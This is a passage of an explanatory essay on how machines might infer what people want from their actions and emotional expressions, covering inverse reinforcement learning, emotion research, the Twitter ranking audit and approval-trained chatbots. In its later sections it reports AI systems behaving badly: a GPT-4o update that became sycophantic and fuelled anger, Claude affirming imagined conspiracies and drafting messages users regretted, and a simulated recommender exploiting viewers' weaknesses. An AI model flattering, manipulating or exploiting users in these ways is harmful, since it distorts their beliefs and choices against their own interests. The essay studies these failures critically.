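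The model does not include anger, but Harriet's case has a similar structure. She sits down intending to help patiently with the homework, then slaps Alice. Calling in her sister instead is like taking the longer route. A program that allowed for such precautions could infer that Harriet values patience and expects to lose it.

This approach works because Evans and colleagues chose the list of possible biases. Their list contains no planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants, so the program never considers one. Excluding such a planner is a sensible normative assumption, but the program did not learn it from the walks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any such list is limited to the biases we know about, and that a program designed to learn the biases itself would still need some constraint on what counts as an error.

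A program that learns people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommendation system designed to get people to finish videos. Some features of each video matched a viewer's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited weaknesses. A system that used both got viewers to finish about 77 per cent of the videos, but on average left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose what each viewer would like best got them to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off. The sizes of these effects depend on the formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the danger is real. A machine that can predict when Harriet will lose her temper could use that moment to suggest a break or to sell her something.

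Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it would be safer for machines to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and then deduce their values from behaviour. This is sound advice if the machine has another source of evidence, such as asking people when they are calm. It doesn't help a machine that can only observe behaviour, because the machine must assume something about how people's values lead to their actions before it can infer any values.

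### When the model of the person is wrong

Any usable list of biases will leave something out, so it matters how much a mistake in the planner affects the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises two discouraging theoretical results. The first is that inferring rewards with an incorrect model of behaviour almost always gives an incorrect reward. The second is that when people choose from a continuous range, as when Harriet decides how loudly to speak, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

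These results are less alarming than they sound. The result about tiny errors doesn't show how often they lead to an incorrect reward, and that reward may be only slightly incorrect. More usefully, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate looked for the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour tolerates error in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A constant misjudgment of how random Harriet is does little harm, as we have seen. A model that leaves out short tempers does much more, because her slaps are concentrated on evenings with Alice and so look like evidence of how she feels towards Alice.

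The method also may not show that anything has gone wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be their own. Robbie would get a precise set of numbers for Harriet whether or not her choices fit the model.

Even with the right planner, Robbie cannot fully determine Harriet's reward from her behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a family of different rewards fits the same behaviour, however much data the observer has. For example, we could give every situation an arbitrary bonus. Each time Harriet acts, we add the bonus for her current situation to her reward and subtract the bonus she can expect in the next one, discounted for the delay. Over a long enough period, these terms cancel,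 apart from the bonus for where she started. Every plan open to her therefore gains the same amount, and her behaviour does not change. This ambiguity is harmless while her actions have the same consequences, but if those consequences change, the bonuses may no longer cancel and Robbie's predictions could be wrong.

People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work on people's errors assumes that a person's policy is fixed. Harriet might take a course on managing her temper and slap Alice less each month. An observer who assumed her policy was fixed might average the months together and miss the improvement, which is some of the best evidence of what she wants.

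### Values that explain other values

So far Robbie has tried to explain each act by a reward. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that Robbie could also infer some of a person's values from their other values. De Font-Reaulx has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He inferred this from other things the cousin surely wants, such as staying healthy.

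His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to predict that she would also wash her hands, or that she would skip the vaccination if she were already immune. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that the value of an outcome is whatever value it has in itself, plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value:

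*V*(outcome) = value in itself + expected effect on other valued outcomes

This could help Robbie a lot in interpreting the slap. A settled wish to hurt Alice would give Harriet reasons to want other things. She might look forward to evenings alone with Alice and be sorry when the sister offered to help. If Robbie finds nothing like this, but finds that Harriet pays for a tutor and worries about Alice's marks, then the slap is an isolated act that the rest of her values do not support, although her anger about the homework fits them well.

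But we can't rule out the reversed pair from the structure of her values alone. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, reversing the value that each thing has in itself also reverses the value of everything else, and leaves all the connections unchanged. A reversed Miriam wants flu, so she wants to avoid the vaccine, but she gets vaccinated because she always acts against her own wishes. Her values are as well organised as the real Miriam's. To rule her out, we have to assume, as de Font-Reaulx does, that people mostly try to get what they want and often succeed. His proposal shows how much an observer can learn given that assumption.

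He also leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on mistakes. If someone wants to smoke only because he wrongly thinks it harmless, it is unclear whether a machine should help him smoke. The same question arises if Harriet wants to punish Alice only because she wrongly thinks Alice heard her.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context and change over time. A reward function can record that Harriet ranks holding back above slapping, but not that she thinks slapping is *cruel* or that a good mother is patient. They think an AI assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

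This has an obvious advantage in Harriet's case. Robbie can know that he should not hand her a slipper to slap Alice with, even if he does not know whether she really wanted to slap Alice. A decent nanny would refuse without first estimating the caring factor, and would refuse a sadist just as firmly.

An assistant that meets the standards of a good assistant still has to infer preferences from emotional acts. A good nanny needs to know whether Harriet would like to talk about what happened, whether she would want someone to step in next time, and whether her remark that she was finished with homework for ever was a decision or just temper. To find out, the nanny has to judge which of the things Harriet did and said that evening expressed what she wanted. Agreed standards still require normative assumptions, but they make some of these assumptions explicit, so that Harriet can object to them,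 as can Alice when she is old enough.

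## Emotional expressions as evidence of what people want

Robbie can learn something from the anger behind the slap as well as from the slap. In Russell's story, Harriet is angry about Alice's unfinished homework because she wants Alice to have a better chance in life. The slap, taken as a choice, is evidence of what Harriet wanted to do to Alice that evening, while the anger is evidence of what she wants for Alice, since a mother who did not care how her daughter did at school would probably not have noticed the unfinished homework.

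### Working back from the emotion

Psychologists call this kind of inference *reverse appraisal*, a term that the review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* credits to Celso de Melo and colleagues. Since emotions depend on what people want and believe, an observer can start with the event and the emotion, and look for the wants and beliefs that would make sense of them. Bayes' rule gives the form of the inference:

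*P*(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ *P*(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × *P*(beliefs, desires)

Suppose Robbie thinks there is an even chance that Harriet cares a lot about Alice's schooling. Unfinished homework makes Harriet angry with probability 0.6 if she does and 0.1 if she doesn't. After seeing her get angry about it, Robbie should be about 86 per cent sure that she cares, since 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

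Robbie doesn't have to feel anything to reason like this. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) points out that people may be reasoning quite coldly when they use a partner's expressions to predict what the partner will do. This partly answers Russell's worry that machines cannot simulate an experience to find out what emotion it would cause. But Robbie still needs to know how likely each emotion is, given what a person wants and believes, and people probably learn some of that from their own feelings.

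Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to reverse appraisal too. To rule out the possibility that the mother wants Alice to fail, Robbie has to assume that people are generally pleased to get what they want. Few people would dispute this, and children seem to rely on it very early. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which 18-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, could tell from someone's reaction that the person liked a food the child did not.

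### Faces and actions together

Wu and colleagues tested how well adults can infer a person's desires and beliefs from a facial expression. In their first story, a woman called Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a different, safe one. Then she learns whether he is alive. The experimenters told 52 participants the outcome, showed them a photograph of Grace's reaction, and asked how plausible each combination of belief and desire was. Participants could tell what Grace wanted, but in six of the eight versions of the story they could not tell what she had believed. Some photographs blended surprise with pleasure or distress. A separate group could see the surprise when asked about it, but the original participants made little use of it when judging Grace's beliefs.

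Adding a photograph of Grace's face before she knew the outcome helped a great deal, and 57 new participants rated the right combination highest in all eight versions. If she looked pleased beforehand and unhappy afterwards, she had evidently been wrong about the plane. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found a similar difference in 122 children with an average age of five. When a character looked equally happy or unhappy before and after an event, the children worked out what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed.

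Reactions can also indicate how much someone expected. *People Form and Use Inferences Based Purely on Others' Simple Affective Responses* (Dashti, Hare and Vollberg, 2026) reports four studies in which participants judged from reactions alone whether a person had high or low expectations. These judgments also affected how participants treated the person in dictator and ultimatum games.

Wu and colleagues' other story is closer to Harriet's case because Grace herself acts. On a visit to a chemical factory, she finds an unlabelled container of white powder and puts some in John's coffee. Depending on the version, she thinks the powder is sugar or poison. When her act made sense given her belief and desire, 49 participants identified both from a single photograph of her reaction to the outcome. When it didn't, they still got her desire right but misjudged her belief. For example, when she wanted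 John to live but thought the powder was poison, they decided that she must have thought it was sugar. Another 53 people saw her face both before and after the outcome, but they identified both her belief and her desire in only one of the four versions in which her act made no sense.

People seem to find it hard to believe that someone knowingly did what she didn't want to do. Wu and colleagues mention coercion, addiction and compulsion as cases where this could mislead an observer, and a lost temper is surely another. Someone who saw Harriet slap Alice and then look horrified would probably be right to conclude that Harriet hadn't wanted to hurt Alice. But they might wrongly assume, for example, that Harriet had expected the slap to be only a tap.

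Such mistakes are what Bayes' rule predicts for an observer who thinks people usually act sensibly. Wu and colleagues asked separate groups how likely each combination of belief and desire was to begin with, how likely Grace was to act as she did given each combination, and how likely each expression was. They then multiplied the answers:

*P*(belief, desire | evidence) ∝ *P*(later reaction) × *P*(earlier reaction) × *P*(action) × *P*(belief, desire)

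The first three terms on the right all depend on what Grace believes and wants. The reactions also depend on what she did, and the later one depends on the outcome too. The results closely matched participants' inferences, with correlations of 0.95 or higher. When the researchers left out the reactions, the correlations for the two coffee experiments fell to 0.53 and 0.38, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 when they left out the action instead. Grace did the same thing in every version of the coffee story, so only her face and the outcome could distinguish one version from another. The results therefore don't show that faces are generally more informative than actions.

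### From one choice to twenty emotions

To infer what someone wants from their emotion, an observer must know what a person with certain wants would feel. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) studied how people make that prediction, using a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

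The model begins with a player's choice and infers what the player values. In simplified form, it assumes that players maximise:

*U* = *m* × money won − *a* × amount ahead of the other player − *b* × amount behind

Other terms in the model represent how much players care what the audience thinks of these values. If Arthur splits, the model infers that he probably cares less about money than a player who steals, dislikes taking advantage of people, and expects his opponent to split too. People who saw the same choice made very similar inferences.

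The model then compares the outcome with what Arthur wanted, with what he expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these comparisons to predict how strongly he will feel each of twenty emotions. For example, when Arthur's opponent steals and Arthur gets nothing, observers expect him to feel more envy and contempt if he chose to split, and more guilt if he also tried to steal.

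Houlihan and colleagues used predictions from 554 observers to teach the model how each emotion word relates to these comparisons. They then tested it on predictions from 1,512 observers about twenty players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "software engineer at Google". The model scored 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that didn't use a player's choice to infer their values and expectations scored 0.76, and one in which players cared only about money scored 0.66. The full model was much better than these versions at predicting how observers would adjust their answers for a particular player, scoring 0.44 against 0.09 and 0.12. For instance, observers thought the software engineer would mind being taken advantage of more than a city councillor would, and so would feel more envy when it happened.

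Robbie could use a model like this to check his explanation of the slap, by comparing Harriet's reaction to Alice's crying with what a sadist would feel. But Houlihan and colleagues tested only whether the model agreed with human observers, not whether either was right about what players feel. They also mention that people make systematic errors in some predictions of this kind. A machine that matched human observers perfectly would make those errors too.

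### What a person wants, and for whom

Harriet's anger probably means that the homework matters to her, but it could matter for several reasons. She may want Alice to have a better chance in life, or she may just want obedience, a quiet evening, or no more embarrassing letters from the school. Her reactions to other outcomes would help distinguish these reasons. If Alice copies the answers from a friend, a mother who wanted quiet will be content, but one who wanted her daughter to learn something will not. If the teacher cancels the homework, a mother who was angry about disobedience will have no more reason to be angry, while one who worries about Alice's prospects may be annoyed with the teacher.

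It is harder to infer from people's emotional expressions how much they care about others than which outcomes they value. *Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* reports an experiment using an ultimatum game with several issues to settle at once. The 323 participants saw agents react, more or less strongly, to different allocations of resources. They then estimated which outcomes each agent valued and how it weighed its own interests against the other player's. They judged what an agent valued more accurately when its reactions clearly distinguished one set of preferences from another. Their estimates of its concern for the other player were less informative, clustering near the middle of the scale and corresponding only weakly to what a Bayesian model inferred from the same reactions. Participants may have had firm assumptions about how selfish people are,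 or the scale may have been a poor measure.

If the same is true outside the laboratory, people will learn more easily from Harriet's anger that she values good marks than how far she values them for Alice's sake. But the slap put Russell's caring factor *C* in doubt, and *C* concerns how far she values them for Alice's sake.

In 2025, Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, described a computer model that estimates something very like *C*. It represents a player's concern for others by an angle *θ*:

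*U* = cos *θ* × own payoff + sin *θ* × other's payoff

At 0 degrees the player cares only about their own payoff, and at 45 degrees they care about both players' payoffs equally. Dividing by cos *θ* gives Russell's formula, with *C* equal to tan *θ*. The model updates its estimate of the angle after each choice and each facial expression. A partner who looks happy when both players cooperate, and regretful after taking advantage of the other, probably has a larger angle than a partner who shows the opposite pattern.

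Terada and colleagues applied the model to existing data from 711 people who played twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. One participant was given a bad report of the partner at the start, so the model began with an angle of 0 degrees. The partner then played generously and showed joy and regret at the right moments, and by the last round the estimate had risen to 41 degrees, a caring factor of about 0.87.

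Across all the games, the model's angles had a correlation of 0.36 with participants' final ratings of their partners, accounting for only about 13 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Its predictions of cooperation had a correlation of 0.42 with what participants expected, accounting for about 18 per cent. Terada and colleagues suggest that some people may pay more attention to actions than to faces, which the model does not allow for. They also took the model's assumptions about when people show joy, regret or anger from theory, without checking them against what people feel.

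### Feelings people perform or hide

The experimenters had fixed the partners' expressions in these games in advance, so the expressions did not come from feelings. Some partners followed an exploitative strategy but looked happy about cooperation and sorry after taking advantage. The model rated them as more caring than their strategy suggested. A swindler could benefit from the same mistake. For example, if Colin wants Daniel to guarantee his loan, Colin has good reason to look delighted to see Daniel.

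A sign of real pleasure that nobody could fake would help show what people want. Some psychologists have proposed the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth. But *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* finds no study that fully supports treating it purely as a sign of felt pleasure.

People also hide what they feel. When Harriet's manager humiliates her, she may smile and nod, and a colleague watching through the glass would conclude that she did not mind. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding emotions could make inferences harder in real life than in their experiments, where every expression matched what Grace wanted.

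### How much a scowl reveals

Psychologists disagree about how closely facial expressions match feelings, even when nobody is pretending. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people often express the same emotion differently, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions or none. Someone may scowl when concentrating, for instance. Researchers have also not studied the effects of culture and context well enough to say how far their results generalise.

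Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of whether each of these emotions occurs together with its complete predicted expression, and found an average effect of only 0.13. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a broader analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.31, and people who had the emotion showed the expression about 22 per cent of the time.

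*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that their own data show a substantial association between emotions and the predicted facial signals, as much as one and a half times the average effect in social psychology. An effect that large can still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a given moment, so both sides can be right about the numbers.

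An observer who knows the situation can learn a lot from a face that would be ambiguous in a photograph. Suppose that Harriet is angry one-tenth of the time, and that she scowls 22 per cent of the time when angry and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If Robbie sees her scowl and knows nothing else, the chance that she is angry rises from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. If she isn't scowling, it falls only to about 8 per cent, so the absence of a scowl is only weak evidence that she isn't angry. But if Robbie also knows that Alice has just thrown her exercise book across the kitchen, and this already makes the chance that Harriet is angry 50 per cent, the same scowl raises it to about 81 per cent.

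Culture affects the strength of an expression as well as its meaning. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, largely from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least twelve dimensions of what people said they felt. The movements that went with a given experience were often similar across cultures, but many differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions. A machine trained on American faces might therefore recognise a Japanese mother's disappointment but misjudge its strength, and so misjudge how much she cared about what disappointed her.

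Some of the dispute may matter less for learning about preferences than for identifying emotions. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, a face that looks angry may convey condemnation. If Harriet scowls at the blank page to show disapproval, without feeling angry, Robbie will be wrong that she is angry but right that she wants the homework done.

### Anger about something else

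Robbie can also be right about the emotion but wrong about the preference. If Harriet is still furious with her manager when she gets home, her anger may carry over to the homework. Suppose that on such an evening she would be angry about unfinished homework with probability 0.8 if she cared a lot about Alice's schooling and 0.7 if she didn't. Her anger should raise Robbie's estimate of the probability that she cares a lot from 50 to only 53 per cent. If he doesn't know about her day, he will still raise it to 86 per cent.

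He could make a worse mistake by combining what he sees at home with what her colleague saw through the glass. Harriet smiled at her manager and shouted about a coat on the floor, so he might conclude that she can put up with humiliation but cares strongly about tidiness.

Robbie could test this by watching whether Harriet's anger depends on the thing it seems to be about. If Alice hangs up the coat at once and Harriet is just as angry, the coat may not have been the trouble. One evening would not settle it, since anger can outlast its cause. But if over several months Harriet ignores coats on most days and shouts about them only after a bad shift, while unfinished homework annoys her even on a relaxed Sunday, Robbie can be fairly confident that she cares about the homework and not the coats.

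## Systems that learn from emotionally charged choices

Robbie could tell Harriet's anger about homework from her anger about coats because he had months of evenings to compare. Social media companies have records of millions of people, but these mostly show what each person did in the moment, such as which posts they opened, answered or lingered over. Suppose Harriet reads a post saying parents like her ruin their children, and stays up until one in the morning arguing with strangers. A program that ranks posts by how likely she is to respond will then show her more posts like it. It treats her replies as a revealed preference for such posts, though the next morning she may wish she had never seen the first one.

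### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these companies to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether the guest loves chips and wants more or hopes somebody will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. In their model, a company faces this problem even though it wants only to make its users happy, because it can see only how long they stay. Greed may make the problem worse.

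The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one stream of posts or videos:

1. Each video has some value for the reflective self, but watching it uses time that the person could have spent on something else.
2. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to it.
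3. With probability *p*, the video appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop.
4. If the video does not appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stay.
5. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account what the impulsive self will do.

On average, a person who opens the app watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos that they want and another *p*/(1 − *p*) after they have had enough. Suppose that a video Harriet wants is worth 3 to her and the time it takes is worth 1. She gains 2 from each video she wants and loses 1 on each of the others, so the value of a session is:

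2/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Videos on offer | *q* | *p* | Average number watched | Value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 (24 if she opened the app) | 0 (−9 if she opened the app) |

If the company judged its changes by how much Harriet watched, it would choose the videos that are hard to stop watching, which leave her with almost nothing, over the interesting ones. If it went a little further, she would foresee a loss and delete the app. The numbers are only illustrative, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit. They note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

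In the model, a person's real preferences are those of the reflective self. Critics of the idea of an inner rational agent would object to this normative assumption. It is reasonable for someone who hopes the host will move the chips, but less so for a grandmother who can't stop looking at photographs of a new baby. Kleinberg and colleagues partly allow for her case, since they don't think every appeal to impulse makes people worse off.

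### What Twitter's ranking selected

In the model, engagement and value *can* diverge. To find out whether they do in practice, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes.

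In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that hid their Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, since someone who follows angry people will see many angry tweets under any ranking. Participants read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

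The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that wants people to return will try to please them. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

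In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site when it ranked their tweets than when it showed them in chronological order, so judging by their behaviour, they preferred the ranking. When Milli and colleagues asked users, they preferred the ranking only slightly, and for political tweets they preferred chronological order. This is good evidence that engagement overstates how much people want to see angry political tweets. But it is an average, and some people may differ from it. A tenants' organiser, for example, may want to hear about every illegal eviction in the city, and may blame herself if she stops being angry about them.

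### Ranking by what people say they want

A natural remedy is to rank tweets by people's answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader wanted to see less like it. They then picked the top ten of each person's twenty or so tweets. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those picked by Twitter's ranking.

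Most of the reduction in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, evidently because people dislike hostility more when they are its target. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading Twitter's selection.

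Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate. A hot state may also have contributed, since participants answered just after reading each tweet and some were probably still annoyed. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference *reduced* the tendency to show people posts from their own race or religion. If the political bias is partly deliberate, asking people again when they are calm would not remove it.

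Milli and colleagues got better results with a small change to how the simulation broke ties, which were common because there were only three possible scores. When they favoured tied tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell greatly and people did not see more from their own side. Readers lost nothing by their own ratings. But the preference for civility came from the researchers, who would need a further argument to apply it to tweets that readers had said they wanted.

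The simulation used a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Nobody used the new timeline, so the audit can't show whether people would have been glad to have it after a month of use.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots can learn from momentary reactions more directly, because a company can use people's approval of an answer as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophancy went beyond flattery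 to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

Approval could produce this. Suppose Harriet's manager humiliates her, and that evening she asks ChatGPT whether she should resign. If it tells her that she deserves better and should send the email now, she will probably like that more than a suggestion to sleep on it. She gives the answer a thumbs-up, and nobody asks her later whether she still agrees with it.

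According to OpenAI, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

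The same kind of feedback also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

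### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of those they found, Claude agreed that a user's relatives were conspiring against them, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message in a courtship and specified how many hours to wait before sending it. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

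To study approval, the researchers classified over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, a user sent a message that Claude had drafted to a partner, a relative or an ex, and regretted it almost immediately. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

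Sharma and colleagues did not follow the same people from approval to regret, so their results do not show that people approve at the time and regret it later. Regret was often one of the signs that a distorted action had occurred, so low ratings for those conversations are to be expected. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed a lot of it. Many of these messages led to a rejection or a quarrel, so some of the regret may be outcome bias. The complaint "It wasn't me" is more informative, because it would be just as true if the message had worked.

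Users who had come to believe something false with Claude's help mostly did not regret it. Most of them still believed it, and users rated such conversations above average. A company that judged conversations by later regret instead of immediate approval would therefore catch cases where a user sent an unwise message to an ex, but miss cases where a user came to believe in an imaginary conspiracy.

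Besides using raw approval, companies often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward when training a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 made-up prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers had little effect on how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model did not have the strong bias toward such answers that users' ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

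### Overriding people for their own good

A company that learns to distrust momentary approval may overcorrect. Suppose a widow listens to her late husband's voice messages every night, cries, and goes to sleep late. In the app's records this looks like a compulsion, and a designer trying to serve what she would want on reflection might make the messages harder to find. She would be appalled, because listening to them is one of the few things she is sure she wants. The father who is still angry at the hospital where his son died would have a similar complaint if a ranking designed to reduce anger hid reports about patient safety. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions.

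OpenAI tries to avoid both errors in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value. Past conversations and memories are also evidence, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

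In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants. Its example is an angry email that the user might regret on reflection. The model may point this out and help the user think, but it should not treat the decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

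This seems right for Harriet's resignation. She loses very little if ChatGPT writes the email and asks whether she wants to send it tonight. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so give little help with difficult cases. Suppose a man has put up with his brother's insults for twenty years, and one evening he finally gets angry enough to write that he won't be coming at Christmas. He may be in Emily's position, with a feeling that is more accurate than the judgment that led him to keep excusing the insults. If so, a gentle reminder that he might regret the email could lead him to abandon a sensible decision. The Model Spec also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, which is not evidence that they do it.

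### Asking later, setting rules and discounting emotion

Companies could ask people later whether they were glad about what they had seen or done. Sharma and colleagues propose that chatbots periodically check in with users and that companies train chatbots on long-term outcomes, but they tested neither idea. The Twitter audit gives only indirect support, because its participants answered immediately. Later answers would also have the faults of hindsight. The donor who gave £200 after seeing a starving child might well say in a survey the next week that the appeal had manipulated him.

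Some researchers look at whether people come back instead of asking them questions. The two-selves model gives this some support, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But Harriet opens the app both when a session is worth 19 to her and when the videos are hard to stop watching and a session is worth only 1. Researchers can infer from her return that she expects to gain something, but they can't tell how much.

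Another remedy is to let people set rules in advance, such as turning off autoplay or asking for a break every twenty minutes. In the two-selves model, a pause that gave the reflective self the decision after every video would cut the number of hard-to-stop videos Harriet watches from 14 to 5 and raise the value of her session from 1 to 10. That result assumes a pause puts the reflective self back in charge, but an angry person may spend the pause composing a reply. Kleinberg and colleagues offer a way to think about such designs but did not test them. A major advantage of rules is that the user decides what counts as a lapse, so the widow need not set a rule about her husband's messages.

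But calm people are bad at predicting how they will feel, so many who need a rule won't make one. Rules can also conflict with later instructions. On Sunday Harriet tells her chatbot never to help her write to her manager after nine at night, and on Tuesday at ten she tells it to forget that and start typing. Treating instructions as the clearest signal of what she values doesn't tell the chatbot which one to follow, because she gave both. She could have decided on Sunday that cancelling the rule would take until morning. The woman with the violent husband arranged something similar when she gave her sister the phone.

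Companies might instead give less weight to what people do in a hot state. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on ordinary biases by Horter and his colleagues, in which discounting suspect choices worked well only if a second model could recognise the bias. With anger or grief, a program would have to detect the emotion and then judge whether it was distorting the choice or was the reason for it. The program would also give the company a running estimate of when each user was upset, which would be valuable to advertisers. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement only as far as it predicts what people say they want. This avoids guessing at moods, but it would carry over any bias in what people say, including their tolerance for attacks on the other side.

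The remedies also differ in how easily users can notice a mistake. If an app pauses to ask the widow whether she wants another message, she can say yes after a brief annoyance. But her husband's messages may stop appearing, and she may never learn why, if the app gives less weight to what she does when she is crying without telling her.
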